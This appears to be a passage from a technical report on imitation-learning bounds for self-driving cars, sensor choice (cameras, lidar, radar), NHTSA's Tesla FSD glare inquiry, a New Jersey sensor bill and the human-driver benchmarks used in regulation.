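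Σ p(y_T) p(y_S | y_T) π(a | y_T) ln( π(a | y_T) / p(a | y_S) )

where the sum runs over all actions and everything the car and the human might perceive. If the car's readings determine exactly what the human perceived, the bound is zero.

This bound is infinite for a human who always obeys the light, with or without the detector, because any mistake by the car is something the human would never do. So let the human follow the light 99% of the time, braking in 1% of encounters when it is off and failing to brake in 1% when it is on. Without a detector on the car, the geometric means are

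brake: 0.99^0.1 × 0.01^0.9 = 0.016

carry on: 0.01^0.1 × 0.99^0.9 = 0.625

They add up to 0.641, and the bound works out at −ln 0.641, or 0.44 nats. With the 95% detector, the chance that the light is on is 68% after an "on" reading and 0.6% after an "off" reading. Repeating the calculation gives 1.31 nats for an "on" reading, which occurs in 14% of encounters, and 0.026 nats for an "off" reading. The average is 0.21 nats. (This matches the information that the detector supplies about the light only by coincidence.)

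The detector therefore halves the bound, but a safety requirement isn't written in nats. Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a total variation distance:

distance ≤ √(D/2)

If encounter scores range from 0 to 1, this distance is also an upper bound on the gap. The actual distances in the table come from comparing the policy with the human directly.

| | No detector on the car | 95% detector on the car |
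|---|---|---|
| Bound on the divergence | 0.44 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Distance allowed by Pinsker's inequality | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Actual distance | 0.11 | 0.06 |

After conversion, the bound is more than four times the true distance in one column and more than five times in the other. The bound for the car with the detector is about three times the true distance for the car without it. A regulator couldn't tell from the converted numbers alone that either car performed well.

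A more exact conversion helps when the outcome is rare. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Pinsker's inequality simplifies a tighter one that a computer can solve numerically, and that the two differ most for small probabilities. If the human crashes once in 100 encounters, the car's crash rate is at most 20.5% at a divergence of 0.44 nats and at most 12.4% at 0.21 nats. The bound on the gap then falls from about 0.20 to 0.11. Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes, and other inequalities give better bounds there.

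The divergence also depends on how consistent the human driver is. If the driver follows the light 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the bound is 0.69 nats without the detector and 0.33 with it. The same detector therefore removes 0.35 nats from the bound instead of 0.24.

*To Distill or Decide?* gives a bound for whole drives that avoids this problem. It compares an expert who sees the full situation with a policy that sees less. At each step h, the policy picks one possible situation at random, according to how likely each is given everything it has sensed, and does what the expert would do there. If the total reward for a drive lies between 0 and 1, then

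gap ≤ 2 (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

where ε_h is the chance that the policy's single best guess about the situation at step h is wrong. An on-board sensor lowers the bound directly by making these guesses more accurate. In the one-step indicator scene, the 95% detector reduces ε from 0.1 to 0.05 and the bound from 0.2 to 0.1. The policy's actual distance from a human who always obeys the light falls from 0.18 to 0.07.

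On a longer drive, the errors add up. Over 200 steps, an ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 20, which is useless when the gap can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would require the best guess to be wrong no more than once in 40,000 steps. The sum also includes mistakes about things that don't affect driving, such as the colour of the car ahead.

### A sensor's value depends on the others

Ranking sensors by how much each one lowers the bound can fail. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) show why with an example in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. A human driver looks ahead and hears car horns from behind and from the side. The recording contains only images, and the self-driving car has no microphone.

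In the model, the front, rear and side views are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The horn is 1 if an odd number of the views are 1, and 0 otherwise. The right action is always to match the horn. The human does this, and so always scores 1. A car that sees all three views can calculate the horn's value, so it also scores 1 every time. If the car lacks any one view, the horn is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other two show, so no policy can average more than 0.5.

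| Sensors on the car | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Any one camera | 0.5 |
| Any two cameras | 0.5 |
| All three cameras | 1 |
| Microphone alone | 1 |

The three cameras shrink the bound only when they are used together. An engineer who tested them one at a time would therefore conclude that all three were worthless, and one who added them in turn would give all the credit to the last one. If the car already has a microphone, the cameras add nothing, even together.

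Real horns don't follow such a neat rule, but more realistic sensors can behave the same way. The table below gives the guaranteed gap in the indicator scene for several sets of detectors, fitted to both the drone and the car.

| Detectors | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.099 |
| One, right 85% of the time | 0.099 |
| Two, each right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors | 0.048 |
| One, right 95% of the time | 0.050 |
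| Two, each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors | 0.012 |
| Two, each right 95% of the time, always wrong together | 0.050 |

One 85% detector does not shrink the bound, but two shrink it slightly more than a single 95% detector does, because two "on" readings are strong enough evidence to change the guess. With the better detectors, the second shrinks the bound less than the first, and not at all if both fail in the same encounters. Two cameras facing the same low sun might fail together, but a camera and a radar are less likely to, which is a reason to combine different kinds of sensor.

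How much a sensor lowers the bound therefore depends on the car and its other sensors. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the design of self-driving cars. It uses simulations of 205 urban driving scenarios to find the positions where the planning software needs other vehicles to be detected. A program then searches for the cheapest set of sensors, detection algorithms and mounting points that covers all of these positions in every weather and light condition considered. In this calculation, a lidar has value only if it covers positions that the cameras miss, and it may be indispensable if it fills the last gap in coverage.

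Milojevic and colleagues' method favoured cameras when they prioritised price and weight, and lidar when they prioritised energy and computing power. The method treats each object as either detected or not detected, and it doesn't compare the car with a human. Their work shows that engineers can choose sensors as a set, but it doesn't show how much a set shrinks the performance gap.

### The most that any policy can achieve

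All of these bounds limit how badly a particular policy can do. We can also judge a sensor by how well the best possible policy could do with it. If even that policy would fall short of a human driver, better software can't close the gap. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper limit on the best policy's performance. It introduces the problem with the dispute over whether a car with only cameras, the approach Tesla favours, can be as safe as one with Waymo's wider range of sensors.

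The ceiling for a single decision has two inputs:

- q, the best average score that a policy can get without looking at the sensor at all, on a scale from 0 to 1
- I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true situation

The theorem limits the best average score with the sensor to the largest p that satisfies

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ I

The expression on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability p and one with probability q. The limit comes from comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which each reading comes from an unrelated encounter. No policy can score more than q in the imaginary world, because the readings there are useless. The KL divergence between the two worlds is exactly I, which limits how much a policy's score can differ between them.

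Suppose a car scores 1 if it brakes exactly when the indicator light is on, and 0 otherwise. If the light were on half the time, q would be 0.5 and the 95% detector would supply 0.49 nats. The ceiling would then be 0.95, which the car could reach by braking exactly when the detector reports that the light is on.

When the light is on in only 10% of encounters, a car that never brakes scores 0.9. The detector supplies 0.21 nats of information, which gives a ceiling of 1 and so imposes no limit. Majumdar and colleagues also allow measures of divergence other than KL. Total variation gives a ceiling of 0.99 here, still above the best achievable score of 0.95. The ceiling can therefore be loosest where a blind policy already does well, as it does in most driving.

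For a drive of several steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards. They calculate the ceiling for the last step, then use it to calculate the ceiling for the last two, and so on to the start. With T − t steps left, the ceiling is

(T − t) × (the one-step ceiling for q and I)

where q is now an average per step. It comes from the best action that the car could choose blindly at step t, added to the ceiling for everything afterwards. I is the information in the reading at step t about where the car would be after a given sequence of blind actions.

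One test of this used a standard puzzle in which a robot stands in a row of five cells, with the goal in the middle and lava at one end. The robot starts in one of the four safe cells at random and has five steps. Each step scores 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 anywhere else. A robot that can't see can reach the goal from every starting cell by moving left, then right, then right again, which scores 3.425 on average. With a sensor that reports cells at random, the calculated upper bound on the average score was 3.5, only slightly above the blind robot's average. Even a robot that always knew its position would average only 4.1, so no sensor could add more than 0.675 to the blind robot's average in this task.

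### Proving that one set of sensors is better

One sensor is sometimes clearly worse than another. Yoon and Kim prove that adding independent noise to a sensor's readings can never make two situations easier to tell apart. But a lidar and a camera each detect things the other misses, so neither is a noisier version of the other. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most pairs of sensors can't be ranked by whether one could imitate the other, so they compare sensors on a stated task.

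Proving that one sensor allows a higher score than another requires a working policy for the first that scores above the ceiling for the second. No policy for the second sensor, including any invented later, can then match that score. Comparing the two ceilings isn't enough, because either may be far above what is achievable.

Majumdar and colleagues compared sensors using a simulated robot that had to get past six obstacles placed at random about a metre ahead. The robot chose one of ten preset paths from a single reading of a noisy depth sensor, and its score was the probability of getting through without a collision. The sensor measured distance in either 50 directions or five. A neural network using the 50-direction sensor got through about 86% of the time. The upper bound for any policy using the five-direction sensor was 79%, calculated with 95% confidence. The 50-direction sensor is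 therefore better for this task, even if the network isn't the best possible policy for it. They showed in the same way that a sensor with a range of 1.5 metres was better than one with a range of 0.9 metres.

The same argument gives a lower bound on the performance gap. If a person could steer the robot past the obstacles 86% of the time, a robot with the five-direction sensor would have a gap of at least 0.07, whatever software it ran. But a ceiling on the robot's success rate that is above the human's score doesn't show that any policy can match the human.

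### From a robot to a car

The calculation in these examples is hard to apply to a car, partly because it considers every possible sequence of actions. The number of actions must therefore be finite and the horizon short. Ten possible actions at each step give 100,000 sequences over five steps, but 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second.

Calculating the performance ceiling also requires a model of the sensor that gives the probability of every possible reading in every situation. For a distance measurement with known noise, this model can be written in one line of algebra. For a camera, it must give the probability of every possible image of a street, in every kind of light and with every kind of dirt on the lens. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work. If the model overstates the sensor's noise, the ceiling will be too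 low, and the calculation could appear to prove that an adequate sensor is inadequate.

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, remove some of these restrictions. Their method allows continuous steering, costs with no upper limit and much longer horizons. They measure cost instead of reward, so the limit is a floor below which no policy can go:

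lowest cost ≥ max over β > 0 of [ min over u of F_β(u) − I/β ]

Here u is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and I is the most information that the sensor could supply over the whole drive. F_β is close to the average cost of those actions when β is small and close to their best-case cost when β is large. The lower bound is therefore a cost between the average and the best case for driving without observations, minus an allowance for the information the sensor can supply.

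Pacelli and Theodorou also explain why the earlier upper bound is often loose. It measures the sensor's information when nobody is using the sensor to steer. A position sensor seems to reveal a great deal about an unsteered car, which could be almost anywhere, but it reveals much less about a well-driven car, which stays close to its lane. They use this to tighten the lower bound on cost. Any policy with a low cost must keep the car near its intended path, which limits the information it can get from the sensor and so raises the lowest cost it could have. The two limits agree at exactly one cost, which a simple search finds.

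The test case was a simulated car that steered along a figure of eight at constant speed for 100 steps, or ten seconds. Its sensor measured position but not heading. With a very noisy sensor, the floor was close to the cost that a standard controller achieved. With an accurate sensor, the floor was about 10% of the controller's cost. Without the tightening, it was negative and so gave no information. Some of the gap between the floor and the controller's cost may exist because the controller is suboptimal, since the true optimum is unknown. The calculation is also not fully rigorous, because it estimates one of its constants from a finite sample.

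The method still requires exact knowledge of how the car moves and of the sensor's noise, which must follow a bell curve. It also bounds only average performance, while rare disasters may matter more for a safety requirement. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) extends the family of inequalities behind these ceilings to the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, but for statistical decisions in general, not for vehicles. Nobody has yet calculated a ceiling for a real car's cameras or lidar in traffic. The figure-of-eight result suggests that such a ceiling would be least informative for accurate sensors, the kind carmakers argue over.

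## When a smaller bound justifies requiring a sensor

In the indicator scene, a detector that reads the lead car's light correctly 95% of the time halves the guaranteed gap, from 0.099 to about 0.050. A regulator might take that as grounds for making the detector compulsory. The full argument needs six premises:

1. The car lacks information that the human driver has.
2. That information changes how encounters end.
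3. The sensor supplies it in the conditions where the car does worst.
4. The learned policy will make good use of it.
5. No cheaper measure works as well.
6. The benefit is worth more than the cost.

The halved bound suggests that the car was missing information. It is weaker evidence than it seems that the car will crash less often, and it is no evidence about the sensor's costs or the alternatives to it.

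### What a lower upper bound proves

An upper bound is a number that the gap can't exceed. Lowering it lets engineers guarantee more about the car, but the true gap may have been tiny even without the sensor.

Much of the fall can come from the original figure being too pessimistic, since it counts every departure from the human's choice as a crash. Suppose a test-track trial shows that unnecessary braking causes a crash at most 2% of the time, compared with 1% for the human's driving. As before, always braking then guarantees a gap of at most 0.009 without the detector. A car that brakes when the detector reads "on" misses the light in 5 encounters out of 1,000 and brakes needlessly in 45, so its gap is at most 0.005 × 0.99 + 0.045 × 0.01, or about 0.005.

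| Evidence | Guaranteed gap without the detector | Guaranteed gap with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Recordings and the track trial | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Both rows use the same detector, but its apparent benefit is over 90% smaller with the trial. The trial also lowers the bound more than the detector does, and it requires no new hardware.

To show that a car *needs* the sensor, a regulator has to have a floor on the gap without it, meaning a figure that no policy could get below, and a ceiling on the gap with it, meaning a figure that at least one working policy stays under. If the law permits a gap of up to τ, the sensor is necessary and useful when

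floor without the sensor > τ ≥ ceiling with the sensor

Suppose further trials establish the exact crash rates: failing to brake for the light always causes a crash, and needless braking causes one 3% of the time. The best policy without the detector is to brake every time, which gives a gap of 0.9 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.018. With the detector, the gap is about 0.006. If the permitted gap is 0.01, no car can meet the standard without the detector. But if needless braking causes a crash only 2% of the time, the gap without the detector is 0.009, and the car passes. Whether the standard requires a detector therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in the crash rate for needless braking, which the drone footage doesn't include.

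The floor has to hold for every policy that a manufacturer might build without the sensor, including one that drives more slowly or uses other equipment. Majumdar and colleagues' limits on sensor-based control could supply such a floor, but nobody has calculated one for a real car in traffic. The ceiling only has to hold for one good policy. It doesn't show that every car with the sensor will be safe, because a manufacturer could fit the sensor and barely use it.

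One reply is that regulators license cars on what manufacturers can prove, so a sensor that makes a proof possible has value even if the car would have driven well without it. This is a fair reason to demand proof, but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer should provide it by adding a sensor or by running a track trial.

### Information that changes outcomes

A sensor can lower the bound without preventing a single crash. Suppose a driver slows down whenever the radio plays a favourite song, which happens in 10% of encounters, and crashes in 1 of every 100 encounters whether or not they slow down. If the recording contains no sound, the smallest guaranteed gap is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, as in the indicator scene. If the recording car and the self-driving car both have a device that identifies the song, the driver's slowing becomes perfectly predictable and the guaranteed gap falls to zero,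 which makes the song detector twice as good as the indicator detector by this measure.

Any information that predicts the human's action counts as useful under the bound, so a regulator has to show separately that the information affects safety. One way is to compare how often people crash when they drive the same simulated encounters with and without the indicator light or the horn.

### Sensors that no driver ever had

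Lidar and radar are the hardest sensors to justify as a way of matching human drivers, because the drivers who gave the demonstrations never acted on lidar or radar readings. These sensors can close a gap caused by hidden information only if they recover something the driver perceived by other means. For example, a driver judges by eye how far away a lorry is and how quickly it is getting closer. When the camera image leaves these uncertain, lidar can measure the distance and radar the closing speed, but neither can detect a horn that the driver heard.

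These sensors can also detect things that a human driver could not. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes radar as particularly effective in rain, fog and low light. Suppose a radar detects a stalled lorry in fog too thick for a person or a camera to see it. If the car brakes, it does better than a human would, so the gap is negative. That is a good reason to want radar, but a rule that cars must be no worse than people doesn't require it, because a person would have hit the lorry too. Requiring radar for this reason would mean setting a standard above human driving.

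Imitation can't teach the car to brake for that lorry, either. In the recordings, drivers who couldn't see an obstacle kept going, so a policy that copies them would learn not to slow down for such an echo. Engineers have to teach the response another way, for example by penalising collisions in a simulator.

The argument that radar closes a gap with human drivers is strongest where people can still see the road and cameras can't, because radar then supplies information that a human would have had. Low sun may be such a case, since a driver can lower the visor or shade their eyes. Where neither people nor cameras can see, radar goes beyond the human standard by supplying information that a human driver would lack.

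### When more inputs make an imitator worse

An extra sensor can make a trained policy worse, even though an ideal policy could simply ignore the readings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that access to more information made imitators worse in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action, regardless of what caused it, and something that merely accompanies the action may predict it better than the cause does.

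The best-known driving example is the inertia problem. Suppose a driver is recorded at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten steps per second, and moves off in the last step. A policy with a speed reading can follow the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" and be right in 299 of the 300 steps. On the road, it would stop at its first red light and stay there. Without the speed reading, it would have to learn to respond to the traffic light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related copycat problem, in which a policy that can see its recent history learns to repeat its previous action.

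Tests on similar recordings won't expose these shortcuts. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. Zhang and colleagues' motorway example, in which a neighbouring car's braking misled the learner, shows the same danger in traffic.

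De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the method first trains policies jointly for many hypotheses about what the expert was responding to. It then finds the right hypothesis by trying the policies in the environment or asking the expert. Ten inputs that each may or may not matter give 1,024 hypotheses, so the search has to be efficient.

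*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) later took a different approach by adding planning at the moment of decision. In simulated control tasks with misleading extra inputs, ordinary imitation methods, including GAIL, failed, while the planner was much more robust. Asking people to compare pairs of trajectories instead of giving demonstrations doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned rewards reflected false causes even with large numbers of comparisons.

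According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another version. The exception is to keep asking an expert for corrections during driving, which is expensive. Researchers also disagree about what causes the failures, and some attribute them to covariate shift.

Closed-loop training should help, because a car that never leaves the traffic light scores poorly in a simulator. The commercial systems of 2026 are therefore more likely to use a sensor well than a policy trained only to imitate human drivers. Developers still have to test whether they do, for instance by altering one sensor's readings and checking that the car's driving changes as it should.

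### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Its public argument against sensor requirements is more about regulation than engineering. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla asks for a "technology-neutral" law and policy based on outcomes. This is a strong objection to basing a sensor requirement on a lower upper bound, because the missing radar has done no harm if a camera-only car crashes no more often than a person in any relevant condition.

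The engineering argument is that sensors can contradict one another. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article from the Chinese car outlet 试驾备忘录 (2026) labelled as AI-generated, summarises Elon Musk's view that such contradictions are more dangerous than relying on a single kind of sensor. According to the article, Tesla developed a high-precision radar, fitted it to some cars, and dropped it because it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. Musk's argument is about the policies engineers can actually train, and causal confusion shows that his worry is reasonable, although in principle a policy that weighs each sensor by its reliability can't do worse with an additional one.

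Tesla has also said that better processing can recover what cameras seemed to miss. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If that is right, the cameras were already capturing the information the car needed, but its earlier software didn't use it.

Musk may have been less sure in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that he acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but thought no radar good enough was available. If this third-hand account is accurate, the dispute is partly about the radars available in 2021.

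Waymo argues that cameras, lidar and radar should be combined because they fail in different conditions. Many Chinese carmakers also fit lidar as a backup. 试驾备忘录 reports an argument from the lidar industry that unusual conditions, though rare across the industry, are a certainty for the driver who meets them. This argument favors judging cars by their tail or maximum gap. Supporters of lidar and supporters of camera-only driving can therefore accept the same facts and still disagree, because a camera-only fleet could do better than human drivers on average and worse in low sun.

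### What the glare investigation found

The best official evidence comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA closed a preliminary inquiry into nine crashes, one of them fatal. It found that the system had not recognised common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

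A companion notice with the same title announces a fuller engineering analysis, which NHTSA opened in March 2026 and which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so NHTSA believes the count may be too low.

These findings are good evidence that camera-only perception can fail in glare and dust, but much weaker evidence for requiring radar. The suspected defect is a failure to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, which might be fixable in a camera-only car without adding radar. Without a mileage figure, the nine crashes don't give a crash rate. The notices also include no comparison with radar-equipped cars or with attentive people driving in the same glare.

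NHTSA has since asked for material that could fill some of these gaps. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, demands the tests and messages behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how accurately it measures relative speed in each, and how many miles Tesla's cars have driven each month in each driving mode. It notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. The investigation therefore concentrates on conditions that the car can't clear, and it reveals little about driving in ordinary rain at night.

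Tesla's 2021 switch from cars with radar to similar cars without it doesn't isolate the effect of radar, because the software changed too. Turning off the radar in a car trained with it would also be an unfair test, because the policy has learned to rely on it. A fair comparison would require training a separate policy for each set of sensors and testing both in the same fog and glare as human drivers. Radar would have closed a gap if the car with it matched people and the car without it fell short. If the car without radar already matched people, any further improvement from adding radar would be above the human standard.

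### A bill that requires more than cameras

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would require every driverless car in a three-year pilot programme to have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities". The bill names neither lidar nor radar, but *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026) reports that it means those two in practice, and that Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi could not operate in the state without new hardware. The bill would be the first state law of its kind, and a nearly identical one is pending in New York. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the New Jersey bill's latest step as its referral to the Senate budget committee on 11 May 2026.

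The bill requires the extra sensors in case equipment fails. If the camera system fails, the extra sensors must be able to detect and track obstacles so that the car can avoid them while it comes to a safe stop. The argument that these sensors are necessary is strongest here, where the worst case is taken over component failures. If a car has only cameras and they all fail, it is left with its memory of the scene, a map and its own motion. Few policies could stop safely on a busy road with only that information.

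How much this matters depends on how often all the cameras fail at once. Separate cameras seldom break down at the same time, but dust can block several together. The bill doesn't define "failure", so it isn't clear whether a working camera that faces the sun has failed. It also doesn't explain why a car needs two extra kinds of sensor to stop when one might be enough. A second backup would help if the first were likely to fail in the same conditions as the cameras, and engineers could measure how likely that is.

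### Cheaper measures

A car that can't see far can drive slowly. If it detects a stationary obstacle at distance d, responds after τ seconds and brakes at b, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = b (√(τ² + 2d/b) − τ)

With a reaction time τ of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration b of 4 m/s², a car that sees 40 metres through fog can drive at 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. If radar extended its range to 120 metres, it could drive at 29 m/s, or 105 km/h. Both cars stop in time, so for this hazard the radar makes the car faster but no safer. The slower car takes about five minutes longer to cover ten kilometres and is more likely to be hit from behind.

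Slowing down works only if the car can detect that its view has shrunk, and NHTSA doubts that it can. 试驾备忘录 reports that in November 2026 Tesla changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather, but gives only owners' impressions of the result. A second kind of sensor could help with this even if it had no other use. When radar detects a vehicle that the camera can't find, the disagreement is a reason to slow down, though Musk treats such conflicts only as a source of confusion.

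Another option is to narrow the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The New Jersey bill would have the state's transport commissioner write guidelines that keep driverless cars off the road in extreme weather. People who still have to travel would then drive themselves, so the risk in a storm would return to the human level, which would meet a no-worse-than-human standard. But some of the worst conditions are hard to exclude. A car can calculate from the time and its heading when it will face a low sun, but it may meet a dust cloud without warning and have to stop safely using whatever it can still sense. The ban on extreme weather would also keep driverless cars out of some of the conditions in which the bill's extra sensors would be most useful.

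Detailed maps can supply lane boundaries and signs that rain or glare hides. They can't show a lorry that broke down a minute ago, and they would not have shown the vehicles that FSD failed to detect. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues also describe radio links that let vehicles share their position, speed and intended path. An ambulance could use such a link to alert a car that has no microphone. But the ambulance would need a transmitter and the car a receiver, whereas a car with a microphone could respond to the sirens that ambulances already have.

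Better software costs the least per car once it is written, but the evidence that it helps in glare is thin so far. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. That update is for recognising a degraded view, so the analysis doesn't show whether photon counting or some later method could restore the view.

### Which backups are worth paying for

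Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, propose judging a component by the capability it preserves when something else fails. Their method lists what a car must be able to do in each condition, such as estimating another vehicle's speed in fog, and what it must still be able to do after each fault. It rejects any design that falls short, even on only one side of the car. It compares costs only among the designs that remain, so no saving can make up for a missing capability.

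The test used an invented car with 18 components, eight of them sensors. The car could do without only the rear camera, and even that depended on what the car had to do after a fault. No two components could be removed together. Reassigning work between components was better than removing them, and having the front lidar take over part of the rear lidar's job cut the estimated lifetime cost by about 5.5%.

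Removing sensors one at a time caused 292 additional shortfalls in coverage if the car had to keep driving after losing a sensor, but 73 if it only had to stop safely. This difference matters for the New Jersey bill, which requires backup sensors to support only a safe stop.

All these results depend on assumed inputs. For example, Ferreira and Fallahi assume that fog reduces a camera to 45% of its daylight performance and a radar to 90%. Engineers would have to replace such figures with measurements before using the method to choose sensors. They would also have to add a human driver to the comparison, because the method compares each design with a reference car.

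Even when safety comes first, someone must decide how much safety is enough, and that depends partly on cost. Suppose a sensor costs $1,000 over a car's lifetime and an average crash costs society $100,000. The sensor pays for itself if it prevents more than one crash per 100 cars. If each car drives 300,000 kilometres, 1% of them in glare, fog or dust, that means preventing one crash per 300,000 kilometres driven in poor visibility. 试驾备忘录 puts the price of a lidar in China at around a thousand yuan, or very roughly $140, although installation, calibration and maintenance cost extra. If the total were $140, preventing one crash per two million kilometres in those conditions would be enough.

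The benefit in this calculation must be the fall in expected crashes. Using the fall in the upper bound would imply that the indicator detector prevents one crash in every 20 encounters. If needless braking causes a crash 2% of the time, the detector actually prevents about one in every 280, compared with a car that always brakes.

Delay can also do harm. Tesla points out that 578 people died on New Jersey's roads in a year, and argues that the bill would postpone the safety benefits of its cars. It also attributes over 94% of serious crashes to human error, but that doesn't show that a camera-only car would avoid them. Tesla's argument against delay is persuasive only if the excluded cars are safer overall than human drivers.

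The invented car without a microphone, which crashed so often near hidden ambulances, had 4.7 fewer crashes per million encounters than a human. A microphone that brought its ambulance crashes down to the human level would prevent another 5 per million. If a regulator bans the car until it has a microphone, and people drive in the meantime, the ban causes 4.7 extra crashes per million encounters during the delay and prevents 5 per million afterwards. It therefore prevents more crashes than it causes once the improved cars have driven about as far as people did during the delay. Reaching that point takes longer if the manufacturer would have added the microphone anyway, and less time if other driverless cars can take over the trips.

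## Which human driver sets the standard

If a regulator bans a driverless car, people will drive instead, and some of them will be tired, drunk or looking at a phone. To find out whether the ban prevents crashes, the regulator should compare the car with the full mix of drivers who would replace it. After a crash, though, a court is more likely to ask what a careful driver would have done. The same car can have a negative performance gap against the replacement drivers and a large positive gap against a careful driver.

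### One cut-in, several drivers

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s when a lorry doing 20 m/s starts to pull into its lane, a manoeuvre that engineers call a cut-in. The car avoids a crash if it slows to the lorry's speed before reaching it. If Δv is the difference in speed, τ the response time and b the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

Δv τ + Δv²/(2b)

This is the stopping distance relative to the lorry. For human drivers, it depends on how quickly they respond and how hard they brake:

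| | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Responds after 1 second | 16.25 m | 22.5 m |
| Responds after 2 seconds | 26.25 m | 32.5 m |

The self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², but it can't detect indicator lights and responds only after 1.25 seconds, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the lorry pulls out 18 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 3.5 m/s. A human who responds after one second and brakes hard stops with 1.75 metres to spare. The other three drivers in the table hit the lorry at 6 or 10 m/s. The car therefore passes the comparison with every driver in the table except the one who stops in time.

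Suppose the lorry is equally likely to pull out at any distance between 14 and 34 metres. In an invented mix of drivers, 70% respond after one second and brake hard, 15% respond equally fast but brake gently, 10% respond late and brake hard, and 5% respond late and brake gently. In 10,000 such cut-ins, the car crashes 2,375 times.

| Reference driver | Human crashes | Car's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, including the drunk and distracted | 2,500 | −125 |
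| Average attentive driver (leaving out late responders) | 1,676 | +699 |
| Careful and competent driver (responds after 1 second, brakes hard) | 1,125 | +1,250 |
| Expert (responds after 0.75 seconds, brakes hard) | 0 | +2,375 |

The people in the training data are another possible reference, and they could resemble any row of this table. A company that records its own trained test drivers will get something close to the third or fourth row, while a drone above a motorway films everyone. The bounds on imitation compare the car with these demonstrators, D, and the law may name a different reference driver, R. The gap to R then has two parts:

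J(R) − J(π) = [J(R) − J(D)] + [J(D) − J(π)]

The bounds limit only the gap between the car and its demonstrators. If the demonstrators here are average drivers, the car has 125 fewer crashes than they do. But the careful driver has 1,375 fewer crashes than the demonstrators, so even a perfect copy of them would fail a test against the careful driver, and this car fails it by 1,250 crashes.

### The lane-keeping regulation

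UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's help. Some of its requirements are numerical, such as a minimum distance of 26.7 metres from the vehicle in front at 60 km/h, according to the 2021 text in the legal database Lexploria. Where the regulation gives no specific condition, the car must reduce the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

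The regulation also requires the car to avoid every collision that is reasonably preventable. It proposes using a simulated driver to determine which collisions those are, as de Gelder and Op den Camp explain in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). The simulated driver is applied to three types of scenario: a cut-in, a vehicle ahead that brakes, and a vehicle ahead that changes lanes and reveals a slower one. If the simulated driver crashes too, the collision counts as unpreventable.

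Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe the two driver models that the regulation offers as guidance. For cut-ins, the first works as follows:

1. It ignores the other vehicle until that vehicle has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
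3. It brakes only if the two vehicles would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and stays there.

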